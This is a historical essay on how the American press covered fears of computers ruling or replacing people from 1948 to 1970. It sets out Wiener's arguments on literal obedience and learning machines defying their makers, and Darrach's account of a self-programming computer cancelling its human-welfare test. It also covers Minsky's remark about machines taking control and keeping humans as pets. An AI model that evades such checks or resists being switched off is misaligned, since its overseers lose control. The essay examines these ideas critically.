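Wiener forecast servitude only in an economic sense. Workers would lose their freedom because the market would set the price of their labour by the price of a machine, not because machines would give them orders. He thought the answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He had taken his concerns to one or two senior people in the CIO, the American federation of industrial unions, who were sympathetic but could do little. He saw no point in suppressing the research, because that would leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He also expected the new science to concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous, and had only "a very slight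 hope" that it would do more good than harm.

*Time* reviewed Wiener's book on 27 December 1948 in "In Man's Image", which described wholly automatic factories as "just around the corner" and said calculating machines might learn from experience like "monstrous and precocious children". The reviewer wrote that one such machine might run an entire industry and replace many of the executives as well as the mechanics and clerks. Wiener had been more cautious about whether machines would replace administrators.

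At the end of the review, Time quoted Wiener's passage about the two industrial revolutions but replaced two sentences with ellipses. One was about Butler, and the other was about the scientists and administrators who might survive. The cuts made Wiener's forecast about jobs harsher and left out his remark about machine dominance. The review included no reply from any other scientist.

Time also popularised Wiener's comparison between faulty calculators and mental patients. According to the magazine, an electrical impulse sometimes failed to settle and circulated through the machine until the whole mechanism oscillated, much as a fear can take over a human mind. Engineers could cure the machine with a strong electric shock or by disconnecting part of it. The comparison made calculators sound more like minds, but it described a fault that left them unable to do sums or rule people.

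### Rule "without seeming to rule"

*Time* returned to the subject with a cover story on 23 January 1950. The cover showed the Mark III, a computer Harvard had built for the US Navy, as a naval officer. The caption was "Can Man Build a Superman?", according to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*.

The article inside was more balanced than its cover. *Time* divided the experts into radicals, who thought that comparing new information with remembered information amounted to thinking, and conservatives, who thought computers were tools that did only what they were told. Howard Aiken, the head of Harvard's Computation Laboratory, led the conservatives, but *Time* reported that he admitted the machines showed, at least in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thinking except imagination. He could not define imagination, but was sure that no machine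 was likely to have any. *Time* also reported that many of Wiener's colleagues accused him of sensationalism.

One of the two forecasts of machine rule in the *Time* article resembles *R.U.R.*, which the writer mentions. *Time* reported that "some philosophical worriers", whom it did not name, suggested that computers would become superhumanly intelligent and develop "wills, desires and unpleasant foibles" of their own. Nearly all the computer builders were worried about the effect on society, but most were less pessimistic than Wiener. Aiken expected computers to take over intellectual drudgery, as power-driven tools had taken over digging and reaping.

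The second forecast comes in the closing passage and is the clearest servitude forecast in the American articles. It starts from a remark by McCulloch that human brains had been getting smaller since the time of Cro-Magnon man, about 20,000 years earlier. He suggested "sardonically", in Time's word, that as society becomes more elaborate, individuals find less need for their brains. The rest seems to be the magazine writer's own speculation:

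1. Computing machines take over more and more of the burden of thinking.
2. People come to specialise in "the simple, narrow tasks of serving the machines".
3. Human brains grow smaller as the machines' brains grow larger.
4. In the end the machines rule, "perhaps without seeming to rule", as the spirit of the colony rules individual ants.

The machines could come to rule without rebelling. Unlike Čapek's robots, they need no desires, because people willingly hand over pieces of their thinking, presumably to save effort. The comparison with ants clarifies what "rule" means. No single ant directs a colony, yet each ant's work depends on what the whole colony is doing. In the same way, people might organise their lives around the needs of a system of machines without ever receiving a command from it.

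The biology is the weakest part. Using the brain less does not by itself lead to smaller brains in the next generation. People with smaller brains would have to have more children, and nothing in the passage suggests why tending machines would have that effect. Even if it did, McCulloch's own example took 20,000 years. But the argument does not need the third step, because people can lose a skill within a generation by not learning it. Harold Nicolson had feared this in London six months earlier, and more recent writers on AI have made similar arguments about gradual dependence.

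The article contained an early example of people working to suit the machines. Mathematicians had to translate each problem into numbers before a computer could begin, and this usually took much longer than the computation. The Mark III was 250 times as fast as the first Harvard machine, so Time expected the people who asked the questions to fall farther and farther behind. "We'll have to think up bigger problems if we want to keep them busy", Aiken said. He was probably joking, but owners had a financial reason to keep such expensive machines busy, since IBM charged $300 an hour for the use of its own.

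*Time* ended with remarks from the young engineers in Aiken's laboratory. They said that when a machine behaved badly, they treated it as a responsible person and blamed it for its stupidity, and when it did well, they called it a tool that clever humans had built. This is a good joke about people who talk of machines as persons, but it doesn't rebut the closing passage, which would apply equally well to tools.

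### Masters, servants and Frankenstein

Two weeks later, on 5 February 1950, the newspaper article *Here come the Robots!* (Lobsenz and Lobsenz, 1950) asked directly whether people would eventually build robots so efficient that they would revolt and "become masters instead of servants". The article is available today because someone insulated a wall of a Minnesota house with the newspaper, and a trade magazine reprinted it in 2014.

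The servants in that question are the robots. *Time*'s phrase about "serving the machines" comes closer to a claim that people will be servants. *Here come the Robots!* also used the word "robot" very loosely. It applied the word to machines that could not plausibly rule people, such as automatic dishwashers, self-defrosting refrigerators, garage doors that opened at the sound of a car horn, and Elektro, a seven-foot metal man that could smoke and speak 77 words.

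Wiener himself gave the rebuttal, telling Lobsenz and Lobsenz that a real mechanical brain would have to be as large as the tallest skyscraper and might need all the power of Niagara Falls. This was reasonable for the parts then in use. A mechanical brain with one vacuum tube for each of McCulloch's 10 billion nerve cells would need as many tubes as about 550,000 ENIACs. But his argument depended on the size of components, and in the summer of 1948 Bell Laboratories had announced the transistor, which could do the work of a tube in far less space.

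Wiener also weakened the reassurance in the same interview by predicting "humanoid slaves" within 25 years, by about 1975. He thought engineers might build brains that ran on chemicals, repaired themselves and learned by trial and error. His main concern was how people would use them. He said machines could supply logic and mathematics, but their answers would be useless to people who had no principles and worshipped power without knowing where it led.

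John Kobler made a similar distinction in *You're Not Very Smart After All*, a long article published in the popular weekly The Saturday Evening Post on 18 February 1950. The introduction called computers "electronic monsters" human enough to have nervous breakdowns, but Kobler himself wrote near the beginning that for all their possibilities the robots "merely count and measure".

Kobler's article in the *Saturday Evening Post* contains Aiken's best-known denial that the machines could think. "They can't think any more than a stone," Aiken said, adding that they were timesaving tools and that there would never be a substitute for the mathematician. Less than four weeks earlier, *Time* had reported a much weaker position, in which he granted the machines everything but imagination. *Time* was paraphrasing Aiken and Kobler was quoting him, so the quotation is better evidence of what he said.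 It isn't necessarily a better guide to what he believed, since Kobler describes him as infuriated by the term "mechanical brains".

Kobler gave the denial some support, much as Hartree had in Britain, by describing how much work people had to do before a machine could start. To find the most economical speeds for a new bomber, one of Aiken's assistants spent two days preparing 100 items of data, and the Mark II then took thirty-six hours to produce 7,920 results. The longest any of the machines had run without a mistake was about two days. A moth had once upset the Mark II's calculations.

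But Aiken also said that "the ultimate goal of calculating machines is to design other machines". He evidently saw no conflict between this and his remark about the stone. A machine can design another by following rules, without understanding them. Anyone worried about Butler's forecast, however, would care more about whether machines can design their successors than about whether they can be said to think.

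Kobler wrote that Wiener saw a "Frankenstein's-monster threat" in automatic control. The threat was that greedy individuals or totalitarian governments might use the machines to rig markets, wreck businesses and restrict liberty more efficiently than Hitler, Mussolini or Stalin. The other danger was unemployment. Kobler quoted the same passage on it from *Cybernetics* that *Time* had used, and kept the sentence about the skilled workers who might survive. He did not mention that just before this passage, Wiener had named the *Saturday Evening Post* as a champion of the free-market opinions he blamed for the danger.

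Wiener's fear of what people would do with machines came from his war work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. He became convinced that computers could lead to disasters greater than the atomic attacks on Japan if they remained in the hands of secret military and industrial organisations, according to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*. In 1947 he refused to speak at a Harvard symposium on computing because the military was using the machines.

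At the end of Kobler's article, the builders replied that computers would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, as the industrial revolution eventually had, and most of them expected a happier and healthier civilisation. Their reply addresses Wiener's point about employment but does not mention dictators. The word "eventually" is also a significant concession, because people could lose their jobs before the new ones appeared.

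### The article *The New York Times* did not print

Wiener had written a more alarming article in 1949, but the public did not see it for more than sixty years. Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited him to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be". *Times* reporter John Markoff told the story in a 2013 article, which the website BeyondTHC reprints.

Markel's paper rejected the first draft and asked for another. It then rejected the second and asked for a copy of the first, so that the best parts of both could be combined. According to Pessimists Archive, Wiener declined because combining them would have taken an impractical amount of coordination. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the surviving typescript in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2012. The copy of Wiener (1949), *The Machine Age*, on the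 Monoskop website is labelled version 3, so there may have been more drafts than the usual account includes. Nothing in this account suggests that the editors thought the article too frightening to print.

In it Wiener gave two reasons why people might lose control of their machines. One was that a machine may follow its instructions exactly, even when they differ from what people really want. Machines would do what people asked, he wrote, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". An automatic factory could bankrupt its owners by taking an order too literally. A machine in charge of military policy could win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything its owners cared about, even national survival. Wiener compared this danger with old stories about people who are granted wishes and use them stupidly.

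The second reason applies to machines that learn, which might disobey. If experience can change what a machine does, its makers cannot be sure that it will keep doing what they intended. In the excerpts printed by Vice, Wiener wrote that every degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compared these machines to a genie that would not willingly go back into the bottle, and he saw no reason to expect them to be well disposed towards people.

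These arguments are better than any in the printed articles because neither requires a machine to hate people or want power. They also answer Aiken's and Lovelace's objection, since the first argument assumes a machine that does only what people order it to do.

Wiener ended the article by saying people could be humble and live well with the machines, or be "arrogant and die". He may not have meant that machines would kill everyone, since the rest of the article is about cruel unemployment and badly directed weapons as well as disobedient machines. A few months later, he said in *Here come the Robots!* that a robot revolt was unlikely. He probably thought foolish orders were the more immediate danger.

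Wiener (1950) presented some of the argument to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he repeated the fairy-tale lesson that a djinnee found in a bottle "had better be left there". He made the full argument again in a 1959 lecture, and that time the newspapers reported it.

### Ten or twenty years

On 18 August 1950, a few days before Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1950) opened an article tied to the book's publicity with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The reporter attributed the prediction to Wiener but did not put it in quotation marks. The words quoted directly from him are milder. He thought that Moscow and the mechanical brains together might drive the United States into a "decade or more of ruin and despair".

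Wiener warned that robot factories would take over the routine tasks of production and that, if the nation misused them, they would cause a depression that made the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke". He estimated that the new tools would need 10 or 20 years to become established, which meant between 1960 and 1970. He thought a war with Russia would cut this to less than five years by speeding up the building of automatic factories. American troops had been fighting in Korea since July, so a wider war seemed a real possibility. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle printed no rebuttal, but it did report Wiener's view that wise use of the machines could give people the leisure they needed for cultural development.

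The reporter also asked what would happen to humans "when the robots take over". In 1948 a headline in the same newspaper had used "take over" to mean taking over the world, and in 1950 the heading above Wiener's forecast was "Will Take Over Tasks". Wiener gave dates for automatic factories and, in the February interview, for humanoid slaves. Neither he nor anyone else in these articles gave a date for rule by machines, but a reader who remembered both headlines could easily have concluded that he expected it within twenty years.

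Time's *Come the Revolution*, published about three years after *Cybernetics* made Wiener's name, reported that he had repeated his forecast about jobs at a management dinner in Manhattan. He said that in a third world war, mechanical men would replace workers who had gone to fight, and would keep the jobs afterwards because they were cheaper. According to the magazine, nobody laughed this time, though people had often dismissed him as an alarmist before.

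Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, told the same dinner that machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. The first figure is suspiciously exact, since the machines had only just gone on sale. Remington Rand's UNIVAC computer could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. A vice president of the company denied that it had created a Frankenstein monster, which for both sides at the dinner meant mass unemployment. He said new tools had always won acceptance gradually.

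### Berkeley's plan for control

Most of these articles gave readers a warning and a reassurance. Edmund Berkeley, a consultant who had spent ten months in Aiken's laboratory during his naval service, tried to work out what a government should do. The final chapter of his book *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949) is about the social control of the machines. He told readers who thought the chapter did not belong in a scientific book to skip it.

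Berkeley disagreed with Aiken about whether machines could think. Because nobody could yet observe how a brain thinks, he defined thinking by behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing a road after reading a signpost. Machines could calculate, draw conclusions and choose, so by this definition they could think. After retelling *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, he called it doubtful that machines "of their own 'free will'" would be dangerous to human beings, but he wrote that the danger would become great as soon as antisocial people had access to the controls.

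Berkeley argued that a computer could be dangerous even though it produces only information, because people build such machines in order to act on the results. A guided missile, for example, carries a mechanical brain so that it can hit its target. He called the combination of a thinking machine and an acting machine a "robot machine" and saw two main dangers in it, physical harm and unemployment. He noted that weapons already existed which, in the wrong hands, could kill most of the people on earth in a day or two, and that scientists had used mechanical brains to work on some of them. This warning is close to a forecast of extinction, although it has people, rather than machines, doing the killing.

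Berkeley suggested private ownership with public regulation for ordinary robot machines, as with railways and banks. The Department of Defense would control guided missiles and automatic gunfire in the United States, and an international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect the factories that could make them. Society would share the profits from automatic machinery with the people who had devised it, and some of the money would support workers who lost their jobs. Berkeley admitted that this assumed people were reasonable, and that they mostly were not. He blamed ignorance, prejudice and narrow loyalties. He wanted a public body, something like a combined Atomic Energy Commission and "Robot Machine Commission", to study the problem, educate people and exercise some control.

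Berkeley wanted the international agency to inspect the problems that operators were solving on giant brains, because the machines could help to design weapons of mass destruction. This would have been hard even with reasonable people, because the punched cards would have shown an inspector only arithmetic, and the operators did not always know what it was for. The Saturday Evening Post reported that Aiken's group had worked on the mathematics of the atom bomb without realising it until Hiroshima. In 1950 IBM's mathematicians were baffled by "Problem Hippo", a calculation of nine million operations from the Los Alamos laboratory.

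Berkeley's plan also does not cover the kind of rule that *Time* imagined a few months later. In the chapter before the one on control, he counted among the future benefits a small pocket instrument that people would carry and talk to whenever they needed to, and which would "guide and advise the man".

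## Wiener's warning, its rebuttal and the automation scare, 1959 to 1970

In a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, Norbert Wiener presented much of the argument that *The New York Times* had left unprinted ten years before. *Science* published a version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), on 6 May 1960. It begins with the popular form of Lovelace's objection, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People concluded that a machine must always remain under human control, and so they dismissed Samuel Butler's forecast. Wiener rejected the belief "in its entirety".

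### How an obedient machine could do harm

Wiener's main evidence was the game of checkers (draughts), for which IBM had a very effective program. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gives a fixed number of points to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the same trick every time. A learning machine stops now and then to review past games, works out which weighting of the points would have best matched wins rather than losses or draws, and plays on with the new weighting. After 10 to 20 hours, he wrote, the machine was markedly better than its programmer, though still clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had chosen the list of factors to count, but the machine had set the final weights itself.

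Wiener allowed that people could perhaps, in principle, understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they might understand it only long after the machine had finished. Control takes information as well as power. He compared these people to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but cannot stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. People might likewise have a working switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power, and Wiener explained why that might not be enough.

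He also repeated his 1949 point that a machine does what people ask and not what they want. His example this time was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. Suppose, using invented figures, that the factory learns to make 100,000 bottles a day while customers buy 60,000. The other 40,000 go into the warehouse every day. The program still counts these as output, which is what the owner asked for, although he wanted profit. The machine follows its instructions throughout, and he could turn it off on any day. But by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has more than seven million unsold bottles and is bankrupt.

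The bottle factory illustrates the problem of purpose better than the problem of speed, since a competent owner would check the warehouse within six months. Wiener's military example illustrates both. He thought people would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines would have to learn from war games with artificial rules for what counts as winning, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Bad rules could lead to the ruinous victory on points that he had described in 1949, and people would not have six months to notice the mistake.

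Wiener also argued from slavery. A slave owner wants a slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also subservient. Wiener objected that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers had dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. As machines operated at higher levels, he wrote, the machine dominance that Butler foresaw would come "nearer and nearer".

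This was the lecture's only argument that machines could come to rule people, and its weakest argument overall. A Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before he became a slave, but Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. The comparison is more convincing as a point about dependence, because a master who no longer understands his own affairs will do what the slave advises, whether or not the slave is scheming. Wiener gave no date for the catastrophe, and he expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than the machine.

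### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had taught an IBM computer to play checkers, published a rebuttal in *Science* later in 1960. Pessimists Archive quotes his argument that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", that it has no will, and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel explained his reasoning more fully to the business magazine *Fortune* a few years later. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported him as saying that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs that changed their own rules, and even machines that designed more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how to proceed. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than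 the machine would have, so people would necessarily stay on top.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a fair answer to the argument about slaves. A checkers program that beats its author has no wider goals, and nothing in Wiener's account of learning would give it any. But the rest of Wiener's case does not depend on machines having a will, since he used genies and other magic as examples of literal obedience.

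The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true in one sense, since a program's moves follow from its instructions and its past games. But Samuel could not have predicted the final weights, and he lost to the program. In explaining why he lost, he also concedes Wiener's point about speed, because someone who would need years to repeat the machine's analysis can't step in to correct it while it is running. Nor does the claim resolve the problem of purpose, since the owner of the bottle factory put in the wrong goal.

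Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the human brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That sum is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion, less than the Apollo moon programme cost. Samuel also made a better objection, that nobody knew how to wire the cells together.

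Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" in later life and called his fears largely unjustified. But in the same comments he undermined an older reassurance, that computers would always take up far more space than the brain. Samuel wrote that this belief was partly why Wiener had still been complacent in 1952. By 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip.

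Newspapers simplified the dispute and, according to Pessimists Archive, presented Wiener as a new and better educated Samuel Butler. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces clippings of two of the headlines without naming the newspapers. One is "Machines That Think Held Evil", where "held" means "considered". Wiener had called machines "effective and dangerous", but "evil" suggests bad intentions, which the machine in the bottle factory does not have.

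The other headline, from 1960, was "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". It identified the experts as employees of IBM, which sold computers, and it denied a takeover, the one part of Wiener's case that Samuel had answered well. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought the dispute was about whether machines were wicked or would conquer the world. They would have missed the question of whether people could give a fast machine the right instructions, which was harder to fit into a headline.

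### Magazine forecasts, 1959 to 1965

Magazine writers had more space, and their worries varied. *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that came with newspapers such as the Detroit Free Press, published "Will Robots Make People Obsolete?" on 4 January 1959, almost a year before Wiener's lecture. The article's writer, Sid Ross, recruited Isaac Asimov, a Boston University biochemist and science fiction writer, to imagine a society in which robots did nearly all the work.

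Everybody in this society has enough of everything, and the biggest event of the year is the world tiddlywinks championship. Only a privileged few may hold a job. Boards of Supervisors have replaced governments. They umpire games and set the exams that decide who may work. Young people form gangs to smash robots, and people pay outrageous prices on the black market for a stick of wood to whittle. Ross wrote that the main struggle would be against boredom, "with the suicide rate zooming as people lose the race".

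Here the threat is that people lose their purpose. The robots take the jobs but never disobey, and nobody goes hungry. Ross attributed an even gloomier line directly to Asimov, that "Man will die off of simple boredom and frustration". Taken literally, this would be human extinction without any killing, rather like the falling birth rate in *R.U.R.* Asimov probably did not mean it literally, since he went on to recommend a balance between boredom and fatigue. He also said the forecast depended on someone inventing a robot brain as complex and as small as a human one, and that he would be glad to be long dead by then.

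The article's only reason for expecting despair was Asimov's opinion that comparatively few people can be usefully creative. He may be right, but people who aren't creative also have friends, children and gardens. Mrs Jones, the article's typical housewife, jealously guards her right to do the gardening. The illustration was more menacing than the text. Gizmodo's *Will robots make people obsolete?* describes it as showing a family jumping into a robot's mouth, and nothing like that happens in Ross's story.

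In the spring of 1961 *Life* published Warren R. Young's long feature "The Machines Are Taking Over", with a subtitle warning that computers might soon "outthink" man. The quotations here come from a Rough Type blog post, *The machines are taking over*, and in them the threat is mostly lost jobs. Young wrote that the American economy was approaching "the point of no return" in its reliance on computers, which were moving into engineering, finance and business and would tend to make middle managers obsolete. Here "taking over" meant taking over tasks, as it had in the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* in 1950.

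Young's evidence of machines outthinking people was weaker. He mentioned computers that wrote "Beatnik poems", probably the verses that Burck later printed in *Fortune*. The program chose words at random from prepared groups to fit set sentence patterns, and one of its poems began "To belch yet not to boast, that is the hug". Young's better example was the Perceptron, a machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognise shapes. Young wrote that it was so complex that Rosenblatt could no longer predict how it would react to a new problem. Wiener had found the same sort of surprise in checkers, but failing to predict how a machine will classify a picture is very different from losing control of it.

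Young's article was mainly about jobs, but it ended on the loss of human control, with a joke as support. An expert he did not name told him that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". Young then repeated a joke that he said computer designers told, in which a weary programmer asks his computer whether there is a God and the machine prints "THERE IS NOW".

*U.S. News & World Report* published an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, in its issue of 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but that the danger came from "intellectual laziness" and the worship of gadgets. If people were not smarter than their machines, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He called talk of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided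 to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever.

The threat in this interview is that people will give away control to machines. Wiener no longer used the image of the clever slave, and his position had become easier to defend. The interviewer used the most alarming words, asking whether machines could declare war and "doom all mankind". Wiener answered "If we let them", and explained that machines would not declare war unless people set them up to do so. He wanted machines that could show what would happen if people pushed the button under various circumstances, and above all when not to push it. These answers are hard to reconcile with Samuel's phrase about a paranoid obsession.

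Wiener also withdrew his 1950 reassurance that a mechanical brain would be as big as a skyscraper. He now said that a machine that would once have been the size of the Empire State Building could fit into a rather small room. He said computers would take many more jobs, and society could "no longer value a man by the jobs he does". He did not think anybody could reverse this, because people could not unlearn how to build the machines. Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the magazine that halting computer technology would be like trying to stop a river from flowing to the sea. He recommended building dams to control the flow.

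By 1964, jobs had become a subject of national debate. That year the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution published a statement on automation and unemployment, whose 34 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Modern Age reported that more than 500 American newspapers and magazines discussed the statement over the following year. According to The New York Review of Books, the committee argued that automation by computer was a radical break with earlier mechanisation, that technological change was speeding up, and that persistently high unemployment was the visible result.

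By the time *The New York Review of Books* examined the claim that computers had already caused mass unemployment, the unemployment rate had dipped below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957. That was good evidence against the claim, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly every job, which was the situation Wiener and *Parade* had in mind.

In October 1964 Burck opened his *Fortune* article by separating three fears about computers: that they would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to humiliate humans, and that their neat answers would tempt people to hand over important decisions. This was more careful than anything else in the popular press, and Burck judged each fear differently. He dismissed the fear of unemployment as the belief of "offbeat groups" such as the Triple Revolution committee, and predicted that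 people would remember the computer for keeping the economy growing.

On the second fear, Burck leaned towards Samuel but also reported the optimists' views. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by this with three years left. It did not happen until 1997. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people, though only after "very smart men have worked very long hours", in Burck's words.

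Burck took the third fear, a kind of lost control, most seriously. He cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who held that human thinking serves many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem at hand. Neisser concluded that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, but that their lack of human motives made them unsuitable for social, military and moral decisions. Samuel, by contrast, had found machines' lack of a will reassuring.

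Burck also summarised an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler. In their example, a computer can work out a highway's route from physical factors alone, without accounting for the ugliness the road will cause. The answer looks so clean and decisive that officials may forget the choice involves a value judgement. Like Wiener, Johnson and Kobler worried that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge.

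Burck called these warnings one-sided, though he thought only fools would ignore them. He replied that the existence of the warnings was evidence that people would heed them. This is a weak argument, because people often ignore warnings. His stronger reply was that a company that handed its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. This holds only while the machine's judgement is worse than a manager's. Once it is as good and much cheaper, the companies that hand over judgement first gain an advantage. The argument also applies less to armies and governments, which don't go out of business in the same way.

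In 1950 *Time* asked on its cover whether man could build a superman. In 1965 the magazine reported in *The Cybernated Generation*, a long article on computers, that most scientists thought people had overstated the likeness between computers and brains. An expert at Honeywell put the machines at about the level of an amoeba. One computer, asked to pick ideal marriage partners, had chosen a brother and sister. Another, asked how amphibians protect themselves, replied that Roman soldiers locked their shields, because it had confused the key words.

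The closing pages of the article treat the computer as an opportunity. They predict that machines will run supermarkets and laboratories and help find cures for disease, and Time called the computer "not so much a challenge to man as a challenge for him". The nearest thing to a warning was a quotation from Wiener's last book, in which he denied that mechanical slaves would give people "a world in which we may rest from thinking". He was warning, as he had in *U.S. News & World Report*, that people could lose control of machines through laziness. The brother and sister would have been a good example, because nobody had told the computer that siblings can't marry, so it had followed its instructions and produced a ridiculous answer.

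### Shakey and the pets

The most extreme forecast of the period appeared in *Life* on 20 November 1970, in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970). The article described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The robot, whose name its builders spelled Shakey, was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top and a radio link to a computer in another room. Darrach watched it follow an order to push a block off a platform. It found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off.

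Darrach then quoted Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. This resembles the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Other researchers told Darrach that Minsky was being hopeful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but they all agreed that such a machine would come.

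This article gives the fullest account among the magazine pieces of how people might lose control. Darrach began with people's dependence on computers, without which industries, airlines, power grids and government offices would already break down. He reported that experts expected economic planners, generals and eventually diplomats to hand over more and more decisions to them. People could program a supercomputer to test whether its decisions were good for human beings. But a computer that wrote its own programs could also write one that cancelled the test, and Darrach pointed out that it could do this without malice. Minsky added that computers would design better computers and that this spiral might get out of control.

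Darrach also asked why people could not just unplug the machine. Minsky replied that switching off a system that defended a country or ran its economy was "like cutting off its food supply". He said the Russians were only about three years behind, and would have the Americans at their mercy if the system were off. Minsky feared that people would depend on the machine too much to switch it off even when they knew they should, whereas Wiener had feared that they would not know when to do so. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that researchers had to solve the problem of control before anybody put computers in charge of vital systems.

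In the famous lines that followed, Minsky said, according to Darrach, that "Once the computers got control", "we might never get it back". People would survive at the computers' sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Butler had forecast nearly the same fate in 1863, but he expected the machines to treat people well because they would need people. Minsky's machines could design and build each other, so people would have to rely on luck. His remark combines replacement with servitude. Just before it, in a sentence without quotation marks, Darrach raised the possibility of extinction, writing that a computer that valued its own efficiency above its ethical obligation could destroy the social order "or destroy man".

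*Life* did report that many computer scientists, mostly hardware engineers, thought talk of autonomous computers was "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach described them as preoccupied with the machines' mechanical operation and included none of their arguments. He ended with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who said that if people and machines ever came into conflict, his loyalties would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

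It's uncertain how accurately Darrach quoted Minsky. Minsky reportedly disputed the quotations, but this is unconfirmed. There is some reason for caution because Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and exaggerated what the robot Shakey could do. He wrote that Shakey rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, inspecting one room after another, and that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months without direction from earth.

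In the retrospective *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), two of whom helped build the robot, described a much more modest machine. It worked in half a dozen specially prepared rooms, among large blocks painted so that its camera could see their edges. It moved "slowly and laboriously" and probably covered less than a kilometre in the entire experiment. At the speed Darrach gave, it would have covered a kilometre in less than ten minutes. But Darrach was right about the ramp task and about Shakey steering by the baseboards. He seems to have started from facts and exaggerated them, and he may have done the same with what Minsky told him.

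There is also evidence that Minsky did talk like this. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalled that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate advised him to ask whether Minsky meant a remark, and not to use it unless he said it three times. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes to Minsky a 1967 forecast that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation", and that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". If the pets remark is genuine, he was joking about pets before Darrach met him, but it could be a garbled version of the line in *Life*.

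The remark about pets therefore sounds like Minsky, but the forecast of three to eight years is harder to accept as his considered opinion, because "within a generation" and the thirty years he gave *Fortune* are both far longer. Even if Darrach got the date wrong, he reported that the colleagues who thought Minsky too hopeful expected a machine of human intelligence by about 1985. In 1982, according to *American Heritage*, Minsky called artificial intelligence one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

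## Why the press told the story this way

Popular stories about computers changed little between the ENIAC headlines of 1946 and the *Life* article of 1970. Reporters described the machine as a brain that was faster than its makers, and eventually someone asked whether it would take over. Historians have explained this by an old habit of calling calculating devices brains, by fear for jobs, by the atomic bomb, by scientists who gave reporters striking quotations, and by plots borrowed from fiction. More than one explanation can be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

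### A habit older than the computer

The historian of technology Aristotle Tympas argued in the *Annals of the History of Computing* in 1996 that people had been calling calculating devices brains for decades before the 1940s. He later wrote on a mailing list for historians that the habit was older than he had realised. He had found it with every kind of pre-electronic device he had studied since, including the slide rule, which people habitually called "brainy". He thought this was why so few objected when journalists presented the electronic computer as a thinking machine.

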